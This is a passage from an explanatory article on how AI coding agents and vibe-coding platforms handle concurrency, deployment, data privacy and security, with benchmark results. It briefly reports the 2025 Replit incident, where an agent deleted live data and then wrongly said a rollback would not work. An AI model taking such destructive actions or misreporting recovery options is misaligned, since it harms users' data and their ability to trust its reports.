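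Users can correct only what they notice, which is the bigger difficulty. Feng and colleagues used automatic tests to find the failures and turn them into messages, so their simulated user missed very little. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates more lifelike users, based on recorded sessions. One of these users, the "vibecoder", starts with a vague overview, raises missing requirements one at a time as the growing program makes them relevant, and approves the work once every externally visible part is right.

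The clinic's owner would do much the same. If patients can't choose their therapist, somebody will complain in the first week, and the owner may be able to fix it with one more message to the platform. The owner will take longer to discover the badly timed reminder, because patients who lose a deposit will probably blame themselves or the clinic's policy before they suspect the software. The owner may not learn that the children's records are combined until a therapist reads the wrong child's notes.

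## Does the design hold up when several people use it and it grows?

The children's records that the clinic's application combined are hard to separate because other parts of the application rely on each account having only one record. The therapist's page loads notes by account, and the refund history is also organized by account. Programmers use the word architecture for decisions like this, which later code depends on and which become harder to change as the program grows. For the clinic, the main ones are how to organize the data, where to enforce the rules, and what should happen when two people act at the same time. Simultaneous use is the easiest to overlook because an application that handles it badly can still work perfectly for anyone who tries it alone.

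### Two patients, one appointment

Suppose the last free appointment on Tuesday is at ten o'clock with a therapist called Priya. Two patients, Ana and Ben, press the booking button at almost the same time. For each request, the server reads the appointments table to check whether the slot is taken and, if it isn't, writes a new booking.

| Time, in milliseconds | Ana's request | Ben's request | Bookings for the slot |
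|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the slot as free | | 0 |
| 10 | | Reads the slot as free | 0 |
| 20 | Writes Ana's booking | | 1 |
| 30 | | Writes Ben's booking | 2 |

Both patients get a confirmation and pay a deposit. The code checked for an existing booking each time, and each check was correct when it ran. The fault is the gap between checking for a booking and saving the new one. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the exact timing of the requests.

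A test with one user never reveals the fault, because that user's requests arrive one after another. The application will usually pass a test with two patients as well. If a browser agent books the slot as Ana, then signs in as Ben and tries again, Ana's booking is already in the table and the application correctly refuses. To expose the fault, a test has to send both requests to the server at the same time, probably several times. A small clinic might run for months without a collision, then get several on the morning when the manager opens the December calendar and many patients book at once.

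The simplest fix is a uniqueness constraint, a database rule that no two appointments may have the same therapist and start time. The database checks the rule as part of each write, leaving no gap between the check and the write. It accepts Ana's booking and rejects Ben's. The application then has to catch the error, offer Ben another time and make sure he doesn't lose his deposit.

Another remedy uses a transaction, a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail. This suits a booking that must create an appointment and record a deposit together. But a transaction alone may not be enough, because under many databases' default settings both transactions can still read the slot as free. To prevent this, Ana's transaction can lock a record that both requests need, such as Priya's calendar for that day. Ben's request then waits until Ana's has finished and reads the slot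 as taken.

The right rule depends on how the clinic works. The constraint has to ignore cancelled appointments, or nobody could rebook those slots. If appointments vary in length, one at 10:00 can overlap another at 10:30, so the rule has to compare whole periods instead of start times.

A rule in the database also covers code that nobody has written yet, such as a page for the receptionist to take bookings by phone. If the only check is in the patients' booking page, the receptionist's page needs its own, which the agent may omit. Adding the constraint later is harder because the database will reject it while the table still contains double bookings, so somebody would have to phone the patients first to resolve them.

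### Twelve products from an empty workspace

In August, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of design in *SWE-Marathon-Ext*. They work at Mercor, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers and so has some interest in showing what models still can't do. Each of the benchmark's 12 tasks is to build a working copy of a well-known business product: Calendly, Figma, Google Docs, HubSpot, Linear, Notion, Shopify, Tableau, Zapier, Zendesk, and two parts of the personnel system Rippling.

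The agent starts with an empty workspace and a specification written by experts, which is much more detailed than a platform user's brief. The specification lists the requests the server must accept and includes instructions for starting the application, but leaves the architecture to the model. Each specification also includes one deliberately hard feature that is central to the product. For Calendly, which lets people book meetings, that feature is offering correct times in every time zone and never double-booking.

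Eight models each built every product three times in the same harness, for 288 runs. Two hidden test suites, weighted equally, then graded each build. One runs 39 to 187 automated tests per product by sending requests straight to the server, and the other uses a browser agent to click through the application. Before accepting a task, the experts had to produce a solution that scored 100% on both suites three times in a row, so every product can be built to pass all the tests.

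| Model | Overall | Server tests | Interface tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 78% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42% | 43% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 39% | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27% | 33% | 20% |

Results varied a lot by type of feature. Across all the models, builds passed 79% of the tests for sign-in, 63% for rejecting invalid input, and 53% for creating, changing and deleting records. They passed 50% of the tests for concurrency, which covers simultaneous requests and duplicate requests, such as when a patient presses "Pay" again because the page is slow. They passed 43% of the tests for rules about time.

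Copies of Shopify, the online shop system, failed the way the clinic's booking page could. When two shoppers tried to buy the last unit at once, the copies confirmed both orders in 22 of 24 runs. Copies of Calendly gave two people the same slot in 16 of 24 runs.

Weak models pull down the averages. In the failure categories that Chauhan and colleagues analyzed, GPT-5.5 failed 19% of the server tests and GLM-5.2 failed 73%. But weak models can't explain the Shopify result. Only two runs avoided overselling, so the four best models must have oversold in at least 10 of their 12 runs. For Calendly, the same arithmetic gives a minimum of only four double-booking runs out of 12, so some of these models may have handled that product well.

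The Mercor team also compares each product's basic features with one hard feature. Shopify copies passed 72% of the basic tests and 8% of those for simultaneous checkout, and Calendly copies passed 84% of the basic tests and 33% of the hard ones. However, the comparison uses each product's best and worst groups of tests, so it would show a gap even if no feature were especially hard. For HubSpot, Zapier and Notion, the worst scores (0%, 0% and 2%) match those products' scores on interface tests, so they may reflect unfinished pages more than difficult logic. Shopify's 8% is more convincing because it matches the product's score for concurrency.

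Time errors can be as hard to spot as double bookings. In 18 of 24 runs, the Calendly copy offered appointments during the hour that is skipped when the clocks go forward. The clinic is closed at that hour, but a related error could still affect it. If a patient books a nine o'clock appointment in February for a date in April, and the application calculates the time from February's clock setting, the appointment will appear at ten once the clocks have changed. A tester who books for the following week will see the right time and miss the error.

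### When the screen and the server disagree

GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, a system for tracking customers and sales, passed about 85% of the server tests but only about 14% of the interface tests. The server could store contacts and move deals through the stages of a sale, but the pages gave users no way to do much of this. The clinic's application would have the same problem if its refund code worked but it had no refund button. A hidden test that calls the refund code would pass, but the manager couldn't refund anybody.

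GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes had the opposite problem. Its pages seemed to complete a task, but the server tests showed that the stored data was wrong, incomplete or unchanged. It was the only one of the eight models that did better on the interface tests than on the server tests.

The clinic's owner would notice a missing refund button within a week. A booking page that shows "Confirmed" without saving the appointment is worse, because the patient turns up and nobody is expecting them. A browser test could catch this, but only if its plan includes more than checking the confirmation message, such as signing in as the therapist and looking for the appointment.

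Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, but eight points lower in these results. GPT-5.5 also scored higher on Senior SWE-Bench's basic rate, which counts patches that work. The two patch benchmarks therefore rank the models in opposite order, so someone choosing between them to build a shop would pick a different model depending on which benchmark they used.

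The models in the study are no longer the best available. The study does not cover Claude Fable 5 or later models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Scores on other application benchmarks have risen fast, so these models probably oversell less often, but the Mercor results don't show whether they have stopped.

### Ten requests later

An application can also start with a sound design and lose it as the owner asks for more. *EvoWeb* tests this with 32 web applications that each grow over ten requests. The later requests add features found on similar real websites. After each one, a browser agent runs five tests without showing the coding agent the results. Three tests cover the new feature, one checks whether it works with an earlier feature, and one repeats an earlier test.

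The main score, Grade, accounts for some users giving up sooner than others. Each request gets an accuracy between 0 and 1. A user with a tolerance of 0.7 stops as soon as a request scores below 0.7, and the requests they never reach count as zero. Grade is the average over every tolerance from 0 to 1.

Suppose three requests score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8. Users with a tolerance of 0.6 or less see all three, for an average of 0.8. More demanding users stop after the second, so the third counts as 0 and their average is (1.0 + 0.6 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.53. The Grade is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.53, or about 0.69.

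Claude Fable 5 scored 0.694 and Kimi K3 scored 0.684, too close to rank. GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 0.622, and the weakest of the 14 models scored 0.162. All eight models with a breakdown by type of test scored highest on earlier features, lower on new ones and lowest on making features work together. The gaps were modest, with average Grades of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51.

Dependence on earlier features seems to lower accuracy in itself. Among the last three requests, accuracy was lower for features that relied on more of the earlier ones. This comparison covers only late requests, so it largely rules out the explanation that everything gets harder towards the end.

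The failures of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models, show how a poor design can cause this. Its applications often kept a separate copy of the data for each page. In the clinic's application, the booking page and the manager's page might each have their own list of therapists. The application works while the lists match, but when the manager adds a therapist, the new name doesn't appear on the booking page. An agent can fix that page, but the problem will return with the next feature unless the agent moves the list to one shared place.

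Fable 5 made this kind of mistake much less often. It failed 8.4% of the tests, compared with 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, and its failures more often involved wrong values or details of appearance.

### Mistakes that stay in the code

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well newer models extend existing programs. Most of the team works at Tencent, which uses the benchmark to develop its own models. The 73 tasks come from 53 open-source projects, and each follows one feature through 2 to 10 stages of its real history. In one example, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then a command that starts one and waits for it to finish, then support for files. The agent gets a precise specification for each stage and always continues from its own code. Hidden tests check each stage and then the whole feature, but the agent gets no report of failures.

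The ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages and completed 28.5% of whole features. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% and completed 49.3%, while GPT-6 Astra passed 67.1% and completed 37.0%. On features with five or more stages, the agents succeeded in 1.5% of runs.

Multiplying the pass rates for each stage explains most of the drop. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, and those that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time. At those rates, they would complete about 25% of features with the average 3.6 stages, slightly below the actual result. Agents that had passed every earlier stage also did no worse at the fourth stage than at the second, so length alone did not lower their pass rate.

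However, agents did much worse after an earlier mistake. They passed the tests for new behavior in 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but in only 22.6% of stages that followed a failure. Differences in difficulty between features could produce such a gap, so Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. The rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. Part of this remaining gap may exist because stronger agents are more likely to have succeeded at the previous stage. But AI judges traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to defects from earlier ones, and a human reviewer agreed in all 90 cases checked.

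In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier mistake. It noticed the mistake in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so finding the fault seems to be a bigger obstacle than fixing it. The agents' own tests were little help. When they passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests for the new behavior passed only 52.7% of the time, and only 24.5% of the time after a failed stage.

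New features rarely broke old ones. Only 3.3% of the runs in which the whole feature worked also damaged something else in the program. This suggests that the clinic's owner would gain more from checking the first version thoroughly than from retesting everything after each request. Not all the inherited defects were architectural. Many failures came from ordinary errors, such as faulty logic or a misread specification, but these have the same effect as a bad design once later code relies on them.

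FeatureArc is close to a code-patch benchmark, with existing projects, precise instructions and hidden tests. The main difference is that SWE-bench gives the agent a fresh, working codebase for every task, whereas FeatureArc makes it build on the code it wrote earlier. Scores on first stages and on whole features rank agents in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A score for single changes can therefore be a fair guide to which agent is better at extending a feature, yet greatly overstate how often any agent will finish one. ViBench likewise found that most models did worse when they extended their own code.

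### What a design looks like when nobody supplies one

In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program without its source code and are free to design it however they like. Yang and colleagues compared the rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of the tests with the human originals. The typical rebuilt program had 1,173 lines of code in three files, against 3,068 lines in 15 files for the original. Models also wrote far fewer functions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs had 16% as many functions as the originals, and those functions were 62% longer on average.

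Some models hardly revised their work. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its attempts it never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built its programs more gradually and modified files 18 times per attempt on average.

Short programs in few files aren't necessarily bad. Some of the missing code probably handled cases that the rebuilt programs got wrong, but some may have been unnecessary. Nobody asked the models to extend these programs afterwards, so the study doesn't show that the designs would have caused trouble. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use. A booking system that searches every past appointment each time it shows the calendar would pass such tests and slow down only after the clinic had been open for years.

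In an interview with Snorkel AI, John Yang said that a model scoring 80% with everything in single Python files would have reached "a meaningful end state", but that researchers could ask for more. A GPT model had already solved a task by then, about a week after ProgramBench came out, so the early zeros do not establish a lasting limit. In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reported that AI could rebuild entire programs without access to the source code. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 tasks with the same premise as ProgramBench and more safeguards against unfair or duplicated tests. These benchmarks mainly show whether a model can reproduce a program's behavior. Most of the programs in ProgramBench are also command-line tools that one person runs at a time, so they provide little evidence about how an application handles conflicting bookings.

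### Can't the platform supply the architecture?

Mercor tested models in a general-purpose harness, not on any vibe-coding platform, so its figures can't show how often an application built with Lovable or Replit would oversell. These platforms' templates and managed databases may supply much of the architecture, so the model wouldn't have to design it.

The objection is correct about the parts that most applications share. But sign-in, which platforms provide ready-made, was also what the models in Mercor's study did best without help. A managed database can enforce a uniqueness constraint and run transactions, but the agent still has to recognize which rules the clinic needs and write them correctly. For example, a therapist sees only one patient at a time, a cancelled appointment frees the slot, and two people may share a gym.

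There is little direct evidence on how much templates help. *EvoWeb* compared two ways of handling the first request for each application. In one, based on the open-source tool Bolt.diy, the model chose a starter template and generated the application from it. In the other, the model could repeatedly run its code, read the output and make changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 did substantially better with the second method. The two setups differed in more than the template, so this doesn't show that templates are useless, but in this comparison a template did not make up for being unable to revise.

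A more specialized template could help much more. Bookings, shops and waiting lists are common, so a platform could write a reliable booking component once, with the constraint and the payment hold built in. Its agent would then use that component whenever a brief mentions appointments. The platform's harness could also test anything with limited places or stock by sending two simultaneous requests. Either measure might prevent more double bookings than a better model would. The clinic could also avoid the problem by connecting an existing booking service.

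Prepared components work less well when a business changes in a way their designers didn't expect. Suppose the clinic starts a back-pain class with eight places. The constraint that allows one booking per therapist and start time now blocks the second person who tries to join. The quickest fix is to remove the constraint, and the class then passes every test with one user at a time. But individual appointments are no longer protected against double booking, and two people can still take the eighth place in the class at the same time. A sound change would keep the constraint for individual appointments and have the database lock the class while it counts the places. To choose that change, the agent has to know why the constraint was there.

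## Does it run outside the test machine, and keep each user's data private?

A booking system with a sound design takes no bookings until it runs somewhere patients can reach it, with a real payment account and a real database behind it. Part of what makes this possible is not code. An environment variable is a named setting that a program reads when it starts, so that the same code can run in different places. The clinic's application needs one set of values for the preview and another for real use:

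| Setting | In the preview | In the live application |
|---|---|---|
| Database address | A database of invented patients | The database of real patients |
| Payment key | A test key, which moves no money | A live key, which charges cards |
| Payment callback address | The preview's temporary address | The clinic's own web address |
| Email sender | A test inbox | The clinic's domain |

An agent can get any of these settings wrong without writing a faulty line of code. If the live application still uses the test payment key, all payments with real cards will fail. If the preview is connected to the live database, any changes made while experimenting will alter real patients' records.

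Secret keys also have to stay on the server, because anyone can read the front end's code in a browser. Some keys are safe in the front end because they only identify the application, but the payment key that allows refunds is secret. If the agent puts it in the front end, the booking page still works, but any visitor who finds the key can use it.

The callback is the message that the payment company sends to the application's server after a deposit goes through, so that the server can mark the appointment as paid. If the callback address is wrong, the patient pays but the server never receives the message, so the hold on the slot expires and somebody else can book it. The server also has to verify that the message came from the payment company, or anyone could send a fake one and book without paying.

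Reminder emails depend on records that the clinic publishes for its internet domain to show that the application may send email in the clinic's name. Without these records, the application can mark every reminder as sent even though most go to spam.

Changing the structure of a live database requires a migration, a script that makes the change and keeps the existing data. When the clinic opens its second site, the agent might add a required "site" field to each appointment. That works on an empty test database, but a live database with several hundred appointments will reject the change unless the script also fills in the field for them. In its documentation, Replit advises users to check after a migration that the old data came across, that new fields hold sensible values and that searches haven't slowed down. Replit also lets users restore the live database to a chosen moment. However,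 restoring this morning's copy erases every booking made since, while the payment company still has the deposits for those bookings.

Almost none of this comes up in SWE-bench, because its tests run in the environment that the benchmark's builders have prepared.

### When the agent has to start the server

*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this work. It has 224 tasks from 127 open-source back-end projects in eight programming languages. In each task, the agent has to write the missing code for one group of server functions, such as those for posting, listing and deleting comments. In 92 of the tasks, the instructions for running the program are also missing, so the agent must write a Dockerfile. This file specifies how to build a container, which packages a program with all the software it needs. The benchmark builds the container, starts the service and sends it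 requests over the network, as a browser would. The agent gets credit only if the service starts and answers correctly.

For those 92 tasks, the researchers measured the two steps separately:

| Model | Services that started | Started services that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 78% | About 80% |
| GPT-5 | Under 50% | Over 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Under 50% | Over 80% |

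GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed more tasks because the service never started than because it behaved incorrectly. The last column may overstate their performance, since it covers only services that started, and those may have been the simpler programs. Across all 224 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 63.2%, DeepSeek-V3.2 50.1% and GPT-5 49.4%. Results also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5 solved about half the tasks in OpenHands and under 20% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness.

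All these models are old now, and platforms now largely handle this step themselves. VibeSDK, for example, packages and publishes the finished application. A weakness that makes a model fail dozens of tasks on ABC-Bench might therefore never affect the clinic. But no platform can supply the clinic's payment account or email domain from a template, and mistakes with these are harder to notice than a server that won't start.

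### An agent with access to the live database

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted live data from an application that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building in a 12-day experiment. Replit at the time used a single database for previews, testing and real use, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The application was only a demonstration, but the data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

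Fortune (2025) reported that the agent afterwards wrongly told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. A clinic owner who believed such a message might have given up on records that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a planning mode that lets users talk to the agent without risking their code.

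Replit now gives every application two databases, and its agent cannot modify the live one. This is a much stronger safeguard than a better model or a firmer instruction, because it works regardless of what the agent does.

The agent can still affect the live data when the user publishes, because Replit then applies the agent's changes to the test database's structure to the live database, including deleted columns and tables. Suppose the agent removes a column for emergency contacts because no page seems to use it. The test database contains only invented people, so the loss does no harm there. If the owner publishes without noticing the change, the real contacts are deleted too, and the clinic has to restore an earlier version.

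### Who can read note 17?

An application that never loses data can still show it to the wrong people. This is the most serious risk for an application with several user roles, and it is very hard to detect by looking at the screen.

Suppose Priya, one of the therapists, opens her list of notes. The page shows only her own patients, as the brief requires. When she clicks on a note, her browser requests note 17 from the server. Her colleague Tom doesn't have note 17 in his list, but he can view the requests his own browser sends, copy one, and change the number to 17. If the server checks only that he is signed in, it returns Priya's note. He can then try other numbers, and any signed-in patient could do the same.

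To prevent this, the agent can write a check into every server function that handles notes, or it can put the rule in the database with row-level security, which controls which records, or rows, each person can read. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives an example for a table of user profiles, with the condition `user_id = auth.uid()`. The database compares the owner recorded in each row with the signed-in user and returns only the rows that match. Like the constraint against double bookings, the rule also covers pages the agent adds later.

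Turning on row-level security isn't enough, because the rule also has to be the right one. Here are four ways the clinic's database might treat a request for note 17:

| Rule for the notes table | Priya | Tom, another therapist | A signed-in patient | A stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Gets the note | Gets the note | Gets the note | Gets the note |
| Anyone who is signed in | Gets the note | Gets the note | Gets the note | Refused |
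| Any therapist | Gets the note | Gets the note | Refused | Refused |
| The patient's own therapist | Gets the note | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Only the last rule matches the brief, but Priya can't tell the four versions apart, and an ordinary functional test gives the same result for each because it checks that permitted actions work. A privacy test has to send the forbidden request directly, because the page has no button for it. An automatic check that checks only whether a rule exists would catch the first version but miss the next two.

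A rule that is too strict is much easier to find than one that is too loose, because Priya gets an empty page and complains. The test plans in Vibe Code Bench caught many faults of this kind, but a rule that is too loose causes no failure unless a plan tests for it. An agent that responds to an empty page by loosening the rule will therefore seem to have fixed the problem, even if every patient can now read the notes.

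### The missing rules in Lovable's applications

On 20 March 2025, Palmer and others discovered that many real applications built with Lovable had missing or inadequate row-level security, the database rules that control which records each user can access (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). The front end of a Lovable application sent requests straight to the database, often with no server program in between to check them. The requests carried a key that anyone could find in the page. Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) explains that this key is not secret and gives no special privileges. It is harmless when the access rules are sound, but with poor rules, a stranger could use it to read personal data and login credentials, and on some sites to add or change records.

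The flaw is listed in the CVE catalogue, a public register of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025) reports that more than 170 applications were exposed. Superblocks sells a competing product, but PT Security's *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025) gives the same figure. The figure is a count of known cases, so it doesn't show what share of Lovable's applications had the flaw.

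Lovable disputes the entry. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. That may be correct contractually, but most people who build on Lovable describe their roles as non-technical, and few of them could write an access rule or recognize a bad one. Lovable's publishing dialog now checks the rules automatically, although the owner can usually publish despite a warning.

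Replit could fix its problem once for everybody, because no customer wants an agent to delete live data. Lovable's problem is harder to fix because the right access rule depends on the business. A clinic might want therapists to see only their own patients' notes, while a small law firm might want every partner to see every file.

### How often is working code also secure?

A patch benchmark can test for such flaws if its builders write tests for them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* with SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. They found features that human programmers had first written with a security flaw and later repaired, removed the code, and asked an agent to write each feature again from a description that didn't mention the danger. One set of hidden tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks for the old flaw.

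One task involves Django's password check. An agent's version was functionally correct, but it responded too quickly for accounts with no usable password. An attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames exist. On a clinic's website, this might reveal who is a patient.

In the original experiments, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code most often, in 57% of tasks. Its code both worked and was secure in 11.8% of tasks. The security company Endor Labs now runs an extended version with 200 tasks and newer models, and tells the agents to follow good security practice. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column is the third divided by the second.

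| Harness and model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working patches that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

The top two rows compare Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in the same code editor. The two models produced working patches equally often, but GPT-5.5's were secure more than twice as often. A benchmark that tested only whether the code worked would have shown no difference between them.

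The newest models do much better, but more than half of their working patches still have the flaw. These rates don't apply to code in general, because every task covers code where human programmers had already made a mistake. A pass shows only that the agent avoided one known flaw. Endor Labs also sells tools for securing AI-written code.

Contamination affects these scores too. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 appeared to write secure code in 46.4% of tasks, but only in 32.4% once Endor Labs stopped counting solutions that the agent had copied or remembered. Fable 5.1's score fell by less than four percentage points. It was also the only model to avoid a flaw that closely resembles the clinic's. In Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices, the original code let anyone on the network read the error log without signing in. The usual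 way of serving a file skipped the sign-in check, so Fable 5.1, after reading the surrounding code, made a protected page instead.

SusVibes tasks are additions to existing programs, so its results don't show whether agents do worse when they build more at once. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October. It made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities, in which the agent writes a few functions, whole files or a large part of the program. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. Six models wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often wrote code that both worked and was secure, in 25.1% of the tasks.

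The larger tasks were harder to get working, but the code was no less secure. The weakness is therefore not specific to whole applications, and patch benchmarks miss it mainly because they don't test for it. But Wu and colleagues found that models almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated policy. The clinic's brief does state a policy, but only in the words "their own patients", which the agent has to turn into a rule about who may read each row.

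*BaxBench* (2025) tests small but complete back ends. A model must build 28 applications in each of 14 web frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. For a calculator application, a functional test sends "3 + 4 - 2" and checks that it returns 5, while an attack sends a command instead of a sum to check whether the server runs it. Because the attacks try to break into the running program, a successful one is unlikely to be a false alarm.

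von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working back ends in 81% of BaxBench tasks and ones that were also secure in 60%. This is far better than the SusVibes results, but it partly reflects how hard the testers tried. When the researchers had an AI write new attacks for the same applications, these marked more than twice as many of the working solutions as insecure. A manual audit of the 71 new security tests found only one that was unsound.

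They then used the same method to create 40 new applications. Sonnet 4.5 got 83% of these working, about the same share as before, but only 36% were also secure. On the ten hardest, which had about five server functions each, that figure was 25%. The clinic's application would have many more functions, and any of them could be missing a check.

### Can the platform catch what the model misses?

Platforms can respond that their customers don't use a model on its own. A platform can give the agent security instructions, scan the finished code and start every project with safe settings. Each of these measures helps somewhat, but none of the results below come from the scanners that Lovable and Replit use.

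Security instructions have had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 which type of flaw to avoid, the share of tasks with secure, working code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer features worked. When the agent had to identify the likely risks itself, the share of working features fell by seven percentage points.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a system that gives agents detailed security requirements. Its results on BaxBench were comparable to those from a prompt written to match the benchmark's own attacks. In one run with the requirements, 16 of 19 working applications withstood every attack, compared with 17 of 26 in a run without them. The runs used different frameworks, and only the run with the requirements used an agent, so the requirements may not explain the whole difference.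 They may still help a platform, which could include them in every project without the owner seeing them.

Conventional scanners search code for patterns that are usually dangerous. Von Arx and colleagues cite several studies in which these scanners missed flaws and raised false alarms. An AI reviewer can also consider what the code is for. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested three models on two sets of known security issues. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the issues in one set and 61% in the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and 71%, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18% and 37%. The sets were too small to rank the models reliably, but even the best result missed 29% of the issues in a set.

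Vercel, the company behind v0, has published a similar test, *DeepsecBench*, of how well models find vulnerabilities in application code. Its score combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 35.58, in a run that took more than three and a half hours and cost $55.98. A platform that charges a few dollars for an application can't spend that much to check every change, although a scan of one small application should cost less.

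Safe defaults are the most promising of the three, as Replit's separate databases show. The equivalent for access rules is a database that refuses every request until a rule allows it. If the agent forgets the rule for notes, Priya sees an empty page and reports it, whereas without this default everyone could read her notes and nobody would know. But the agent still has to write the rule that lets Priya in, and a rule that allows anyone who is signed in would fix her empty page while letting every other signed-in user read her notes.

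A platform could catch that mistake by testing the running application as several users. It could create accounts for two therapists and two patients, have each one request the others' records directly from the server, and show the owner who could read what. An owner who can't interpret a warning about row-level security will understand "Tom can read Priya's notes". But the platform can't decide whether that access is a fault. If Tom covers for Priya while she is on leave, he needs to read some of her notes, and only the clinic can decide which ones and for how long.

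## Are the platforms' applications ready for business use?

Business readiness is how far an organization can use an application without further engineering work. The clinic's owner has to decide whether patients can start booking through this application on Monday. That depends on at least five questions, each partly answerable by measurement.

| The owner's question | What somebody could measure | What the clinic still has to judge |
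|---|---|---|
| Can people finish what they came to do? | The share of test plans that pass, from booking to refund | Which plans must pass before opening |
| Does it hold up when it is busy? | Errors and waiting times with 200 visitors at once | How busy it will get, and how long an outage the clinic can bear |
| Is it secure? | How many forbidden requests succeed | How much risk is acceptable with medical notes |
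| How much work is left? | The hours a person spends before it passes the agreed checks | Whether the owner can do that work or must hire someone |
| What will later changes cost? | The price, time and new faults over a series of typical requests | Which changes the clinic is likely to want |

Averaging the answers into one score would be misleading, because the application has to reach a minimum on each question. If the booking pages are flawless but any patient can open the therapists' notes, the application isn't ready, even if its average is 80%. The minimum depends on the business. A café that takes table reservations can accept a double booking every month, but the clinic can't accept even one leaked note.

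To judge readiness, evaluators have to test the platforms themselves, not just models in a researcher's harness.

### Platforms graded as software agencies

A business that wants custom software traditionally hires an agency, which works out what the client needs, builds the software and keeps it running. SWE-WebDevBench, which Saxena and colleagues released in May 2026, grades vibe-coding platforms on all three jobs. It has 68 metrics, 25 primary and 43 diagnostic, in seven groups. Each request is to create or modify an application, which is either business software with several user roles, like the clinic's, or a product built around AI.

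The researchers tested six platforms in three business domains, which makes 18 combinations, and found four recurring weaknesses:

- Platforms reduced rich business requirements to oversimplified technical plans.
- Polished pages hid back ends that were missing or broken.
- No platform scored above 60% on engineering quality, and the amount of human work needed afterwards varied substantially.
- No platform scored above 65% on security, against a target of 90%, and scores for handling simultaneous use went as low as 6%.

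The 60% and 65% are upper limits and the 6% is the worst result, so none of them describes a typical platform. A security score of 65% does not mean there is a 35% chance of a breach, because a single missing access rule can expose every note.

Saxena and colleagues caution that their findings describe only their own sample and need confirmation from larger studies. If the 18 combinations are spread evenly, each platform was tested in only three domains, so one bad build could change its result a lot. The study is therefore better evidence of common weaknesses than of which platform to buy, especially since at least one of the researchers works on a competing platform.

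GPT-5.5 showed the opposite of the second weakness in Mercor's tests. Its copy of HubSpot had a mostly working server but barely usable pages. The instructions may explain the difference. Mercor listed the requests the server had to accept, while a platform's customer sees only the pages, so the platform has good reason to make those look finished first.

### Do the best-looking applications work best?

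AfterQuery ran one benchmark of appearance and another of function in 2025, and five platforms took part in both.

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) tested the appearance of websites and small web applications made by ten tools. Each tool made 30 of them between 20 and 22 August 2025. In 4,075 side-by-side comparisons, 194 professionals, mostly designers, web developers and researchers, chose which of two results they would be more likely to deliver to a client, without knowing which tools had made them. The study left out sign-in and ignored code quality, accessibility and loading time to measure visual design alone.

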